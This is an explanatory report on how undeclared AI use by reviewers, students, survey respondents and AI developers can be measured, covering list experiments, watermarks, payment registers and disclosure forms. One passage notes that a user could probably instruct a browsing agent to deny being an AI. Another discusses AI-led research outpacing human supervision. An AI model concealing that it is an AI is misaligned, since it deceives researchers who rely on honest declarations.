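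Han and Hashimoto tested the watermark on four small open models. With mixtures of 2,000 web texts at *ε* = 1, the typical error was about 4 percentage points. With only 100 essays on one topic and a weaker privacy setting (*ε* = 2), it was about 11 points. At *ε* = 1, the model had to write about 1.5 answers for each one released, a modest amount of extra computation.

In peer review, carelessness, fear and poor memory cannot distort the results of this design, because reviewers do not report their own AI use. But it would count only text from models whose makers had adopted it and were willing to share the key or do the counting. Like a text detector, it would also miss AI use that came before the writing. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover unlimited use by one person, because many texts from the same reviewer would gradually reveal a surplus of green.

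The watermark is also fragile because the colour depends on the exact wording. Changing one word in the passage the software checks gives the text a new colour at random. If half the reviewers who used AI made such a change, a true share of 30% would be estimated at 15%.

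## List experiments and questions about colleagues

A list experiment, also called the item count technique, hides a sensitive answer inside a count, so respondents need no dice or banknotes. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two halves. One half sees a short list of harmless statements and reports how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half does the same with a list that adds the sensitive statement. Because the split is random, the harmless statements should apply equally often in both halves, so the difference between the two average counts estimates how common the sensitive behaviour is.

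### A list for one journal's reviewers

Suppose a journal asks 1,000 reviewers about their most recent review. The short list, which 500 of them see, has four statements:

- I read the manuscript on a computer screen.
- I wrote part of the report at a weekend.
- I printed the manuscript out.
- I wrote part of the report while travelling.

The other 500 see a fifth statement, "I used an AI chatbot while preparing the review". If the harmless statements are true of 95%, 50%, 30% and 10% of reviewers, 30% used AI, and none of these facts is related to another, the counts would look roughly like this:

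| Count | Reviewers with the short list | Reviewers with the long list | Chance that someone with the long list and this count used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 0% |
| 1 | 162 | 116 | 2% |
| 2 | 235 | 213 | 23% |
| 3 | 88 | 132 | 53% |
| 4 | 7 | 32 | 84% |
| 5 | – | 2 | 100% |

The averages are 1.85 and 2.15. The difference is 0.30, so the journal estimates that 30% of reviewers used AI.

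The last column shows when the method fails to protect a reviewer. If all four harmless statements are true for a reviewer who used AI, the only truthful answer is 5, which reveals the AI use. Such a reviewer might answer 4 instead, which would make the estimate too low. An answer of 0 proves that the reviewer did not use AI. That is harmless here, but it would expose people in surveys where the embarrassing answer is to leave out the sensitive item.

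The journal should mix common and rare harmless statements so that few people agree with all or none of them. It should also avoid statements it can check. If the list included "I returned the review late", the journal could look at its records and subtract that item from a reviewer's count.

### What has to be true for the estimate to work

A list experiment assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the harmless ones, and that people count the sensitive statement truthfully. Either assumption can fail. If one in ten reviewers with the long list reported one item too few to be safe, the estimate would drop by 10 percentage points. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that techniques meant to encourage honesty can backfire by confusing people or making the subject seem more sensitive.

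As in the crosswise model, careless answers pull the estimate toward 50%. Someone who picks a count at random averages 2 on the short list (0 to 4) and 2.5 on the long one (0 to 5), a difference of 0.5.

Researchers can detect some violations from the counts. Anyone who truthfully answers 5 on the long list would have answered 4 on the short one, so the share of fives on the long list should not exceed the share of fours on the short list, except by chance. Passing this test doesn't prove people were honest, since small violations can go unnoticed.

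### The cost in precision

The standard error of the estimate is

√(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₀/*n*₀),

where *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the variances of the counts in the two groups and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of people. With 500 people in each group and a variance of 1 in each, it is √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. If 30% of reviewers used AI, the survey would usually report something between 18% and 42%. It could therefore distinguish a true rate of 30% from the 1% or so that reviewers declare at some journals, but not from 20%.

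If 1,000 reviewers answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would be 1.4 points. The list experiment would need about 19 times as many people to match that. The journal's list above has a slightly smaller standard error, 5.3 points, because statements that apply to nearly everyone or nearly no one add little variance. But a single journal might get only 300 replies, which would raise the standard error to 9.7 points, and the usual range would run from 11% to 49%.

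Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, estimate that a list experiment typically needs 14 times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision, based on the average list in earlier studies. By their calculation, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents gets closer to the truth than a direct question only if lying shifts the direct answers by more than about 5.5 points. The shift would have to exceed 16 points for a comparison of the two methods to show reliably that people lied. Of the 264 list experiments they reviewed, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

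Comparing groups is harder still. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) describes a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which 77% of those in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America had used AI for peer review. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment with 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it exceeds 20 points. Such an experiment could confirm the 46-point gap between China and North America but would probably miss the 15-point gap between Europe and North America.

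A *double list experiment* recovers some of the lost precision. Everyone answers two lists with different harmless statements. Half of the respondents see the sensitive statement on the first list, and the other half see it on the second. This roughly halves the variance, because every respondent provides information about the sensitive statement. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a double list experiment run in July 2026 with 1,996 people who take part in paid studies on the website Prolific. Another 504 were asked directly. The sensitive statement was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study". The paper points out that this covers any such use in a person's lifetime, including use that a study's instructions allowed. A journal that wanted to count breaches of a rule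 would have to write that rule into the statement.

### A test against a real vote

Researchers can rarely check answers to a sensitive question against the truth, but a 2011 election in Mississippi allowed them to. That November, voters rejected an amendment to the state constitution declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, only 44% of likely voters had said they would oppose it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro used public records to find people who had voted, and telephoned 2,655 of them in 19 counties. In those counties, 65.3% of voters had rejected the amendment.

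The direct question underestimated the "no" vote by an average of 25 percentage points across the counties, and the list experiment underestimated it by 18. Randomized response, using a coin, overestimated it by 1.5 points. A third indirect method compared how people rated the governor with and without a reminder that he had campaigned for the amendment. Its estimate was 3 points too high but much less precise.

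The list experiment failed the test of its assumptions. Only 2% of people with the short list counted all four harmless items, yet 5% of those with the long list counted all five items. Some counts must have been wrong, though Rosenfeld and colleagues could not explain why. Their sensitive item was voting "yes", so a truthful "no" voter to whom nothing else applied had to answer 0 and reveal the vote. One in ten people with the long list answered 0.

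The method did get more people to answer. About 2% declined to give a count or said they didn't know, compared with 13% for randomized response and 19% for the direct question. A higher response rate would help in a survey of reviewers only if the answers were true.

Randomized response worked here but failed in several online surveys. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it helped to let people practise first, and to use the coin to change only the answer rather than the question. They also chose counties with an unexpectedly high "no" vote, where they thought people would be most tempted to hide having voted "no". The result may therefore make indirect methods look more useful than they would be on a milder subject, where people have less to hide.

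### How much people usually hide

Blair and colleagues use the term *sensitivity bias* for the error that arises because a question is delicate. (It has nothing to do with a detector's sensitivity.) They argue that it occurs only if four conditions all hold:

1. The respondent has someone in mind who might care about the answer, such as the interviewer, an employer or the respondent's own conscience.
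2. The respondent thinks this person or organisation could find out or guess the answer.
3. The respondent believes that it prefers one answer.
4. The respondent expects to pay a price for giving another.

Researchers estimated the bias in direct answers by comparing them with list estimates. It was usually below 10 percentage points. In 19 studies, people under-reported selling their votes by an average of 8 points. In 21 studies, people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14 points. The average bias was close to zero for racial and religious prejudice and attitudes toward gay people, which surprised the researchers.

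These figures measure the difference between two survey methods. If people also lie in list experiments, as many Mississippi voters apparently did, the true bias is larger. The method is also imprecise, so any one study could miss a moderate bias. Still, the pattern suggests that people hide the most where an authority could punish them.

### Students and AI cheating

The clearest applications to AI come from two studies of students. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. Both groups saw four harmless statements, such as that they had received a top mark or planned to attend summer courses. One group also saw the statement that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The students with the shorter list were later asked directly whether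 they had cheated in this way.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted the design for British undergraduates recruited through Prolific in August 2024. He used six harmless statements, and the long list added a seventh about cheating with AI in the past 12 months. To protect students for whom all or none of the statements were true, he merged those two counts on the long list into one answer, "0 or 7", and treated it as 0. Only one student with the short list had said that all six harmless statements were true, so few people with the long list can have meant 7.

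| | Nguyen and Goto, Vietnam | Newton, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the short and long lists | 457 and 467 | 616 and 640 |
| Admitted cheating when asked directly | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| List estimate | 23.7% | 21.9% |
| 95% range of the list estimate | 10% to 37% | 9% to 35% |
| 95% range of the gap between the methods | 0.3 to 27.7 points | 0.2 to 25.9 points |

Both studies suggest that well over twice as many students had cheated as admitted it when asked directly. Their estimates agree closely partly by luck, because each could easily be off by 10 points. In each study, the gap between the two methods is only just larger than chance could produce. If the studies measured the same thing, their combined gap would be about 13 or 14 points, with a range from 4 to 23.

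Careless answers probably don't explain the whole Vietnamese gap. To turn a true rate of 9.6% into 23.7%, about a third of the students would have had to pick their counts at random. In Newton's survey, random answers would have pulled the estimate toward zero instead, because the answer options for both lists averaged 3 once he treated "0 or 7" as 0. He also excluded anyone who failed both attention checks.

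A more serious problem with the British result is that the two methods offered different answers. Students who received the direct question could choose "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", and 9.4% did. Students who received the list had no such option and had to decide whether to count their use as cheating. If all of the 9.4% had counted theirs, the direct figure would have been about 18%, so most of the gap could have arisen without anyone lying.

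The students' descriptions show that it was unclear what counted as cheating. One who had ChatGPT write an essay plan did not consider it cheating. Another, who had dyslexia, used AI to turn research notes into a first draft, rewrote the draft, and called that cheating. Like randomized response, a list experiment cannot correct for such differences in how respondents define cheating.

In the Vietnamese study by Nguyen and Goto, 22.5% of students openly said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future, almost the same as the list estimate of 21.6%. More than twice as many students admitted planning to cheat as admitted having done so. One explanation is that the university punishes past cheating, with expulsion for repeat offenders, but cannot punish an intention. That would fit the fourth condition of Blair and colleagues. But the standard errors are large enough that the difference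 between the results for past and future cheating could also be due to chance.

The results for smaller groups are less reliable. Nguyen and Goto report that about 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated, 43 points higher than among women in their first two years. The estimate for the younger women must therefore have been about −10%, which is impossible. Nguyen and Goto conclude that universities should manage older female students more strictly, but the data are far too noisy to support that.

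### Asking people about their peers

A simpler way to avoid asking for a confession is to ask people what their peers do. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the share among their peers at about 90%. The University of Chicago's account of the study explains that the students and their peers belong to the same population, so honest and well-informed answers to both questions should agree on average.

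In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas says the true figure is probably closer to 90%. He mentions seeing ChatGPT open on laptops throughout his classes, but acknowledges that the researchers had no record of what students used. In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed other undergraduates the two figures and asked what explained the gap. Most cited shame and fear of seeming incompetent.

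However, the gap could reflect students under-reporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. If the true rate was 75%, they under-reported their own use by 15 points and overestimated everyone else's by 15. If it was 60%, they reported their own use accurately and overestimated their peers' by 30. The survey results are consistent with either case. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, notes that students commonly overestimate how much their peers drink and use drugs, and AI use is easy to notice on a campus where people talk about ChatGPT and leave it open on their screens. The follow-up survey cannot show which case is correct, because its 98 respondents were again guessing about other people.

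The wording may also explain some of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students said they believed the average student used AI. If 60% of students use it, the typical student does, and everyone could truthfully answer "yes". The answers about frequency avoid this problem. Students most often said they used AI on no more than one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five days. Students must have misreported their own use or misjudged that of others, but the answers do not show which.

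At another American college, a liberal arts school, there was almost no gap between students' own reported AI use and their estimates of their peers' use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that students estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, while 62.0% said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The comparison is inexact because one question covered regular use and the other included occasional use. Groups of students who used AI more also gave higher estimates for their peers, which suggests that people partly judge others by those around them.

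Questions about peers would probably work less well for reviewers than for students. Students sit beside each other in class, whereas a reviewer works alone and sees only a few colleagues' finished reports. The reviewer would have to guess from the prose whether a colleague had used AI, and machine learning experts who tried to guess how abstracts had been written did hardly better than chance. After news reports that a fifth of a conference's reviews were AI-generated, many reviewers might also repeat that figure.

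### What a list experiment could add for reviewers

No published list experiment appears to have measured AI use among peer reviewers. The nearest precedent is *Handle with care*, in which Jerke, Johann and colleagues tried the item count technique in a survey experiment about scientific research.

Such a study would be most useful where a venue has banned AI, as ICML did for some of its reviewers in 2026. All four conditions for sensitivity bias clearly held on the signed review form. In the anonymous survey that followed, the second condition held only for reviewers who doubted their anonymity.

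In that survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, while a text detector suggested that about half or more had done so. A gap of nearly 30 points would be unusually large for sensitivity bias alone. From the studies of vote buying, Blair and colleagues predict that under-reporting will rarely exceed 27 points, even for behavior that, like vote buying, is illegal in most countries. Other causes may therefore have contributed at ICML, such as rule-breakers ignoring the survey or reviewers not counting what they had done as AI use.

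A list experiment in the same survey could have helped separate these causes. A list estimate near 50% would have meant that many respondents denied AI use when asked directly. If the estimate had stayed near 22.5%, the missing users would more likely be people who never answered or who understood the question differently, since a list experiment would miss both groups too. With the 732 respondents who said they had been under the ban, the standard error would have been about 7 percentage points, or 5 with a double list. That is less precise than randomized response but enough to tell the two outcomes apart.

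The student studies cannot replace this experiment. In both, the list estimate was about 2.5 times the direct one. Multiplying ICML's 22.5% by 2.5 gives 56%, which is close to what the detector suggested. But the list estimates were also 13 or 14 percentage points higher than the direct ones, and adding that difference to 22.5% gives only about 36%. The student data don't show which calculation is right for reviewers. The students were also judging whether they had "cheated", a much harsher word than "used". Where ICML permitted AI, 91.5% of reviewers admitted using it without the protection of a list, so it would make little sense to assume they conceal as much as students who feared expulsion.

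## Checks on comparable declarations: paid raters, AI developers and financial conflicts of interest

Conferences rarely see how a reviewer wrote a report, but researchers who run online surveys can record what respondents type, copy and paste, and compare it with what each person declares. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) did this with 250 Americans recruited in summer 2025 on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two websites where people do small tasks for pay. The survey asked for opinions about drones and privacy. At the end, it asked whether the respondent had used AI to fill it in and promised that the answer would not affect payment.

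The researchers flagged respondents who had copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, and respondents who had pasted text at least once for every open question. One respondent pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button on the chatbot's website, and deleted those words before submitting.

| Group | Respondents | Flagged for copying and pasting | Said they had used AI |
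|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5-minute survey | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Prolific, 10-minute survey | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Prolific, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| MTurk, 5-minute survey | 49 | 39 | 19 |

If the flags are right, none of the five AI users on Prolific declared using AI. On MTurk, 17 of the 39 flagged respondents did, a sensitivity of 44%. But some of the MTurk admissions may not be real, since two of the ten people not flagged also said "yes". About 41% of the MTurk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together, and Xu and Malkin suspect some people clicked answers at random.

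### Asking people not to use AI

On an opening page, the researchers told the third Prolific group that they needed the real opinions of real people, and asked respondents to agree to work without AI. Respondents could also answer that they could not guarantee this. ICML reviewers did not have that option, since their form had a compulsory "Affirmed" box.

The flagged share was 8% without the request and zero with it, but this is weak evidence that the request worked. If it had no effect, all four flagged people would still have landed in the group without the request about 6% of the time. The 10-minute survey also made no request, and only one person in it was flagged. Xu and Malkin did not find the difference statistically significant, but they still recommend the request because it might have some effect and it reminds respondents what the researchers expect.

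Blocking copy and paste worked badly in a test with another 51 people on MTurk. At least 27% still appeared to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. About 14% seem to have disabled the software that recorded their typing.

In February 2026, the same researchers had three AI agents (programs that can operate a web browser) fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent together completed it 63 times and declared AI use in 61 of those cases. When the researchers asked respondents not to use AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed seven. The agents' declarations were far more accurate than those of the human respondents, although a user could probably instruct an agent to deny being one.

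### Older estimates for survey respondents and crowd workers

People admit to more AI use when the question is about their habits. *Generative AI meets open-ended survey responses* (2025) found that 34% of Prolific users said they had used a language model to help answer open survey questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that the researchers asked about 800 people. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than a tenth said they used it very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

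The 34% is compatible with the 8% that Xu and Malkin flagged on the same website. If a third of respondents each used AI for one survey in four, about 8% of the answers to any one survey would involve it. The 34% is harder to reconcile with the fact that none of Xu and Malkin's respondents admitted using AI. The wording of the promises may partly explain this. The earlier researchers promised that admitting AI use would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies, while Xu and Malkin promised only that it would not affect payment, so respondents who trusted them could still fear losing later work.

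The first estimates of AI use among crowd workers, who are paid to do tasks online, date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid MTurk workers to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% had used a language model. A study of 168 Prolific workers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), set the same kind of task that July without mentioning AI. Its classifier labelled as AI-written 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the rest. Since 53% of workers had copied text, about a third of all summaries were labelled AI-written. These figures are now mostly of historical interest. They were probably never typical of paid online work, because summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a model.

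### When human ratings are the standard for AI

Undeclared AI use by paid workers matters most when researchers use the workers' answers to judge AI. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate model output and 38 to train models.

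Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can grade essays as people do. Raters who work unaided agree with the model's grades 70% of the time, but raters who secretly ask a chatbot agree with the model's grades 90% of the time. If 30% of the ratings come from raters who ask a chatbot, the company will measure 76% agreement and overestimate how closely the model matches human judgement.

Studies of peer review can also have AI-generated text in their human baseline. Fichtl and colleagues compared AI reviewers' scores with human scores from ICLR 2026, where the detector Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Scores at that conference rose with the amount of AI in the review, so the gap between people and models may be wider than the comparison suggests. An area chair at ICML who used a model to combine reviews could add further AI influence to what looked like a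 human decision.

Researchers often learn of AI use by guesswork. Of the 100 experienced researchers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers in their data. Velutharambath and colleagues report that 28 of these 44 took unusually fast completion as a sign, but Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no support to the idea that AI users are the fast ones. Only nine of the 44 researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Six had kept AI-generated answers in their data without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of this survey, which did not forbid it.)

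A rating is also harder to check than a written answer. A worker can show a chatbot two answers, ask which is better and click on that one without pasting anything into the form, and the click looks like any other. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether their respondents had used AI for the multiple-choice questions.

### Grant reviewers

NIH grant reviewers still have to certify that they will not use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, but no published study appears to show how many comply. The applications and critiques are confidential, so outsiders cannot run a detector on them as they did on ICLR's public reviews. Some ICML reviewers later admitted breaking a ban that they had affirmed following, which is a reason to doubt the NIH certifications too.

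### What AI developers report about themselves

AI developers also declare how much of their own research and programming AI does. Governments and safety researchers want these figures because AI that takes over improving AI could advance faster than people can supervise it. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

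The shares of work attributed to AI at Anthropic (26%), Google DeepMind (12%) and OpenAI (46%) are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of all research and development, the second a share of code changes, and the third a share of tasks of a certain length. Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix a fault, the model writes the whole repair, and the engineer sends one line of correction. Google DeepMind would presumably count this as a change that needed a human, while Anthropic could count it as work that Claude led. A company could also raise or lower its share of code changes by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

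Anthropic's estimate has a further problem, because its own models rated who had led the work. A model that does this is a classifier, and its 26% needs the same correction as the share of texts that a detector flags. If the model recognises 80% of the work that Claude really led and makes no mistakes in the other direction, the true share is 0.26/0.80, or about 33%. If it also credits Claude with 10% of the work that people led, the true share is

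(0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) ≈ 23%.

The February figure of under 1% suggests that the rating model seldom gave Claude undue credit at that time. But this may be like testing a text detector on abstracts written before ChatGPT. As people and Claude share more of the work, it is more often unclear who led, and a test on work that people did almost alone reveals little about how well the model rates those unclear cases. To measure its errors, an outsider would need a sample of the work, most of which Anthropic keeps secret, and an independent way to decide who led each piece.

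METR, which ran the trial of software developers, has examined some of Anthropic's evidence from the inside. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", much as a reader might assume that a paper without a declaration was written without AI. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of other evidence.

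METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

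Readers can check little of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public must then rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, since METR did not produce the figures, but the record is still far from open.

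The assessment also found a case where a company's public statement was probably accurate but not very informative. Anthropic's public report in August described AI's speed-up of its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who read only the public sentence could have assumed a factor of 1.3. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

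Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators could then establish whether Anthropic's figures are correct by its own definitions, but this would not make the figures comparable with those of Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

### Payments from industry

The closest parallel in science is the declaration of financial conflicts of interest, because the United States has a nearly complete outside record of payments to doctors. Medical journals expect authors to declare payments from companies with an interest in their research, and US law requires the companies to report what they pay doctors. According to *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, the government has published all transfers worth more than $10 to US doctors in its Open Payments database since 2013. Researchers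 can compare each author's declarations with the database and calculate how accurate they were.

*Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* compared the declarations of 247 American doctors with the payments they had received over three years. The doctors were authors of 56 studies of pelvic mesh, an implant that surgeons use to treat prolapse and incontinence.

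| | Declared a conflict | Declared no conflict | Made no statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received more than $100 | 28 | 101 | 20 | 149 |
| Received $100 or less | 5 | 81 | 12 | 98 |
| Total | 33 | 182 | 32 | 247 |

Of the 149 authors who had received more than $100, 28 declared a conflict, a sensitivity of 19%. Of the 182 authors who explicitly declared no conflict, 101 (55%) had received more than $100, compared with 60% of all 247 authors. A reader who saw "no conflict of interest" therefore learned almost nothing about whether a company had paid the author, as in the hypothetical conference where 10 of 300 AI users declared their use.

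Small sums explain some of the gap. Of the 149 doctors who had received payments, 54 had received between $100 and $1,000 and declared nothing, and they may have thought a few meals too trivial to mention. But without those 54, only 28 of the other 95 had declared a conflict. The five doctors who declared a conflict without any recorded payment may have been right to do so, since a doctor can have interests that the register doesn't cover.

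Doctors who wrote treatment guidelines did no better. Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, looked up 149 doctors who had declared no financial interests while writing guidelines for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Open Payments listed payments to 81 of them (54%).

Surgeons were more forthcoming in *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, a study of 683 authors at two annual meetings of an American society for endoscopic surgery. Of the 559 who declared nothing, 82 (15%) had what the study defined as a significant potential conflict. The study concludes that 88% of authors disclosed appropriately, but most of these had nothing significant to disclose. Of the 165 with a significant potential conflict, 83 (about half) declared something, but 37 of those left out at least one company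 that had paid them, so only 46 of the 165 (28%) made a complete declaration. The 37 resemble a reviewer who truthfully declares using AI for grammar but omits its other uses. The study had to exclude more than half of the meetings' authors, who may have differed from the rest.

A mismatch with the register does not prove that an author broke a rule. Journals often ask only about payments relevant to the work, so an eye surgeon could reasonably leave out a dinner paid for by a company that sells heart drugs. Counting undeclared payments therefore overstates rule-breaking, just as an AI detector does when it flags permitted language editing.

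Still, anyone could have looked these authors up online, and many of them must have known it. If the chance of exposure alone made people honest, declarations of payments should be far more complete than declarations of AI use. They probably aren't because hardly anyone checks before publication, so the chance of being caught is low even though the evidence is public. Audits of AI declarations would also have to actually take place to make people honest.

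Declarations of AI use are harder to check than doctors' declarations of payments, mainly because of who keeps the record. A payment has a date, an amount and a payer, and the payer must report it whatever the doctor declares. The nearest equivalent to the payer would be the company that runs a chatbot, which may hold records of a reviewer's conversations but has no duty to publish them. A reviewer who runs an open model on a personal computer leaves no record with anyone else. Even a full set of conversations would not always settle what the reviewer had to declare, because prompts do not show whether the reviewer had already thought of a criticism.

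Financial records are also incomplete in some countries. In the United Kingdom, where doctors can opt out of being named, only 55% of payments appear under an individual's name, according to an estimate in the review of conflicts of interest. A researcher who repeated the American studies there would find no record of payment for many doctors who had been paid, and would wrongly count their denials as true. Text detectors likewise miss reviewers who consult a chatbot and then write the report themselves.

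## Ways to make declarations more reliable

A clearer form helps reviewers who misunderstood the question or forgot a conversation with a chatbot, but it does little about those who want to hide their AI use. Getting them to disclose it requires giving them less reason to hide it or making it more likely that someone will find out.

### Better questions

Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026), in *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, tested whether a form produces fuller statements than an empty text box. They asked 31 academics to pick a paper they had co-written and describe in their own words how they had used AI for it. The academics then filled in DAISY, an online form on which they rated AI's help with six activities, such as coding and proofreading, as none, low, medium or high. DAISY turned their answers into a statement. The table shows how many statements of each kind contained each of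 five details that publishers ask for.

| Detail | In their own words | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| What AI was used for | 77% | 84% |
| Name of the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Where in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Authors take responsibility | 16% | 81% |
| How much AI contributed | 13% | 74% |

The instructions told participants to name the tool, its purpose and the part of the paper where they used it, and to accept responsibility, but most left out some of these details. Some of the form's gain in completeness may come from practice, because everyone wrote the unaided statement first. The form didn't make people less comfortable with submitting their statement. But Ahmetoglu and colleagues measured only completeness, and nobody checked the statements' accuracy against what participants had done.

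A list of activities can remind people only of the activities on it. DAISY had no category for literature searches, and three participants added one by hand. Others may have used AI to search the literature but not thought to report it.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose sorting tasks by how necessary researchers think it is to disclose AI help with them. Disclosure would be mandatory for creating synthetic data, developing theories and proposing hypotheses; recommended for code, translation and drafting; and optional for editing and formatting references. In their template, authors say which of the mandatory tasks they used AI for, which they did without it, and which do not apply. An author who wants to conceal AI-generated hypotheses would therefore have to write something false instead of leaving a line out. The cut-offs need some judgement, though, because applied strictly they would let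 an author have a model draft the whole paper without having to declare it.

STM, the publishers' trade association, has a similar list. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) divides AI help into nine activities, including language editing, drafting, translation, making figures and finding references. It recommends that each publisher decide whether to permit each activity, whether authors must declare it to editors and reviewers, and whether readers should also see the declaration. The classification covers only manuscript preparation, so it leaves out all three tasks whose disclosure Mohapatra and Pruthi would make mandatory.

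The World Conference on Research Integrity's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (2026) sets out plans for a broader standard on what authors should disclose, where and in what format. The standard is due to follow three rounds of consultation, the second of which ran from July to October 2026. It is for peer-reviewed articles, so it will not cover what reviewers should declare about their reviews.

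Kim and colleagues suggest a form that invites reviewers to report more than using AI to polish their wording. Its sample entry describes using a model to help check whether a particular theorem was correct and asking it several follow-up questions. An area chair could then, for example, ask another reviewer to check the same theorem.

Task lists also ease a dispute over which uses of AI should be exempt from disclosure. Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, quotes Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where it ends. The research ethicists Resnik and Hosseini, whose position Xexéo summarises, would require disclosure only when AI use was intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. Glynn's rule is easier to follow but produces thousands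 of declarations about grammar, as at ICLR 2026. If each task has its own line, readers can skip the entries about grammar and read those about analysis.

The main objection to templates is that people copy them, as 95 author teams did at ICLR. Asking for details that differ from paper to paper makes copying harder. A chatbot can invent such details, but an editor can check a claim about a specific theorem, whereas they can't check "AI improved readability."

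### Making honesty less costly

Most organisations that require declarations don't say what will happen to people who make them. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies. Only one organisation, the publisher Wiley, stated that AI use in preparing a manuscript "is not grounds for rejection". Wiley put this in its guidelines for authors, so the reviewers who might recommend rejection may never read it.

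Li proposes putting the promise in reviewers' guidelines, along with advice on interpreting declarations. Reviewers should not mark a paper down for any level of declared AI use unless they can name a specific problem with the work. Authors who suspect that a reviewer did so should have somewhere to complain.

Such a promise reduces the expected harm from declaring in the decision rule described earlier. In the example given there, an author expected declaring her AI use to harm her as much as a one-month delay, and hiding it to harm her as much as a 0.6-month delay. If the promise halved the harm from declaring to 0.5 months, she would do better to declare even if lying didn't bother her.

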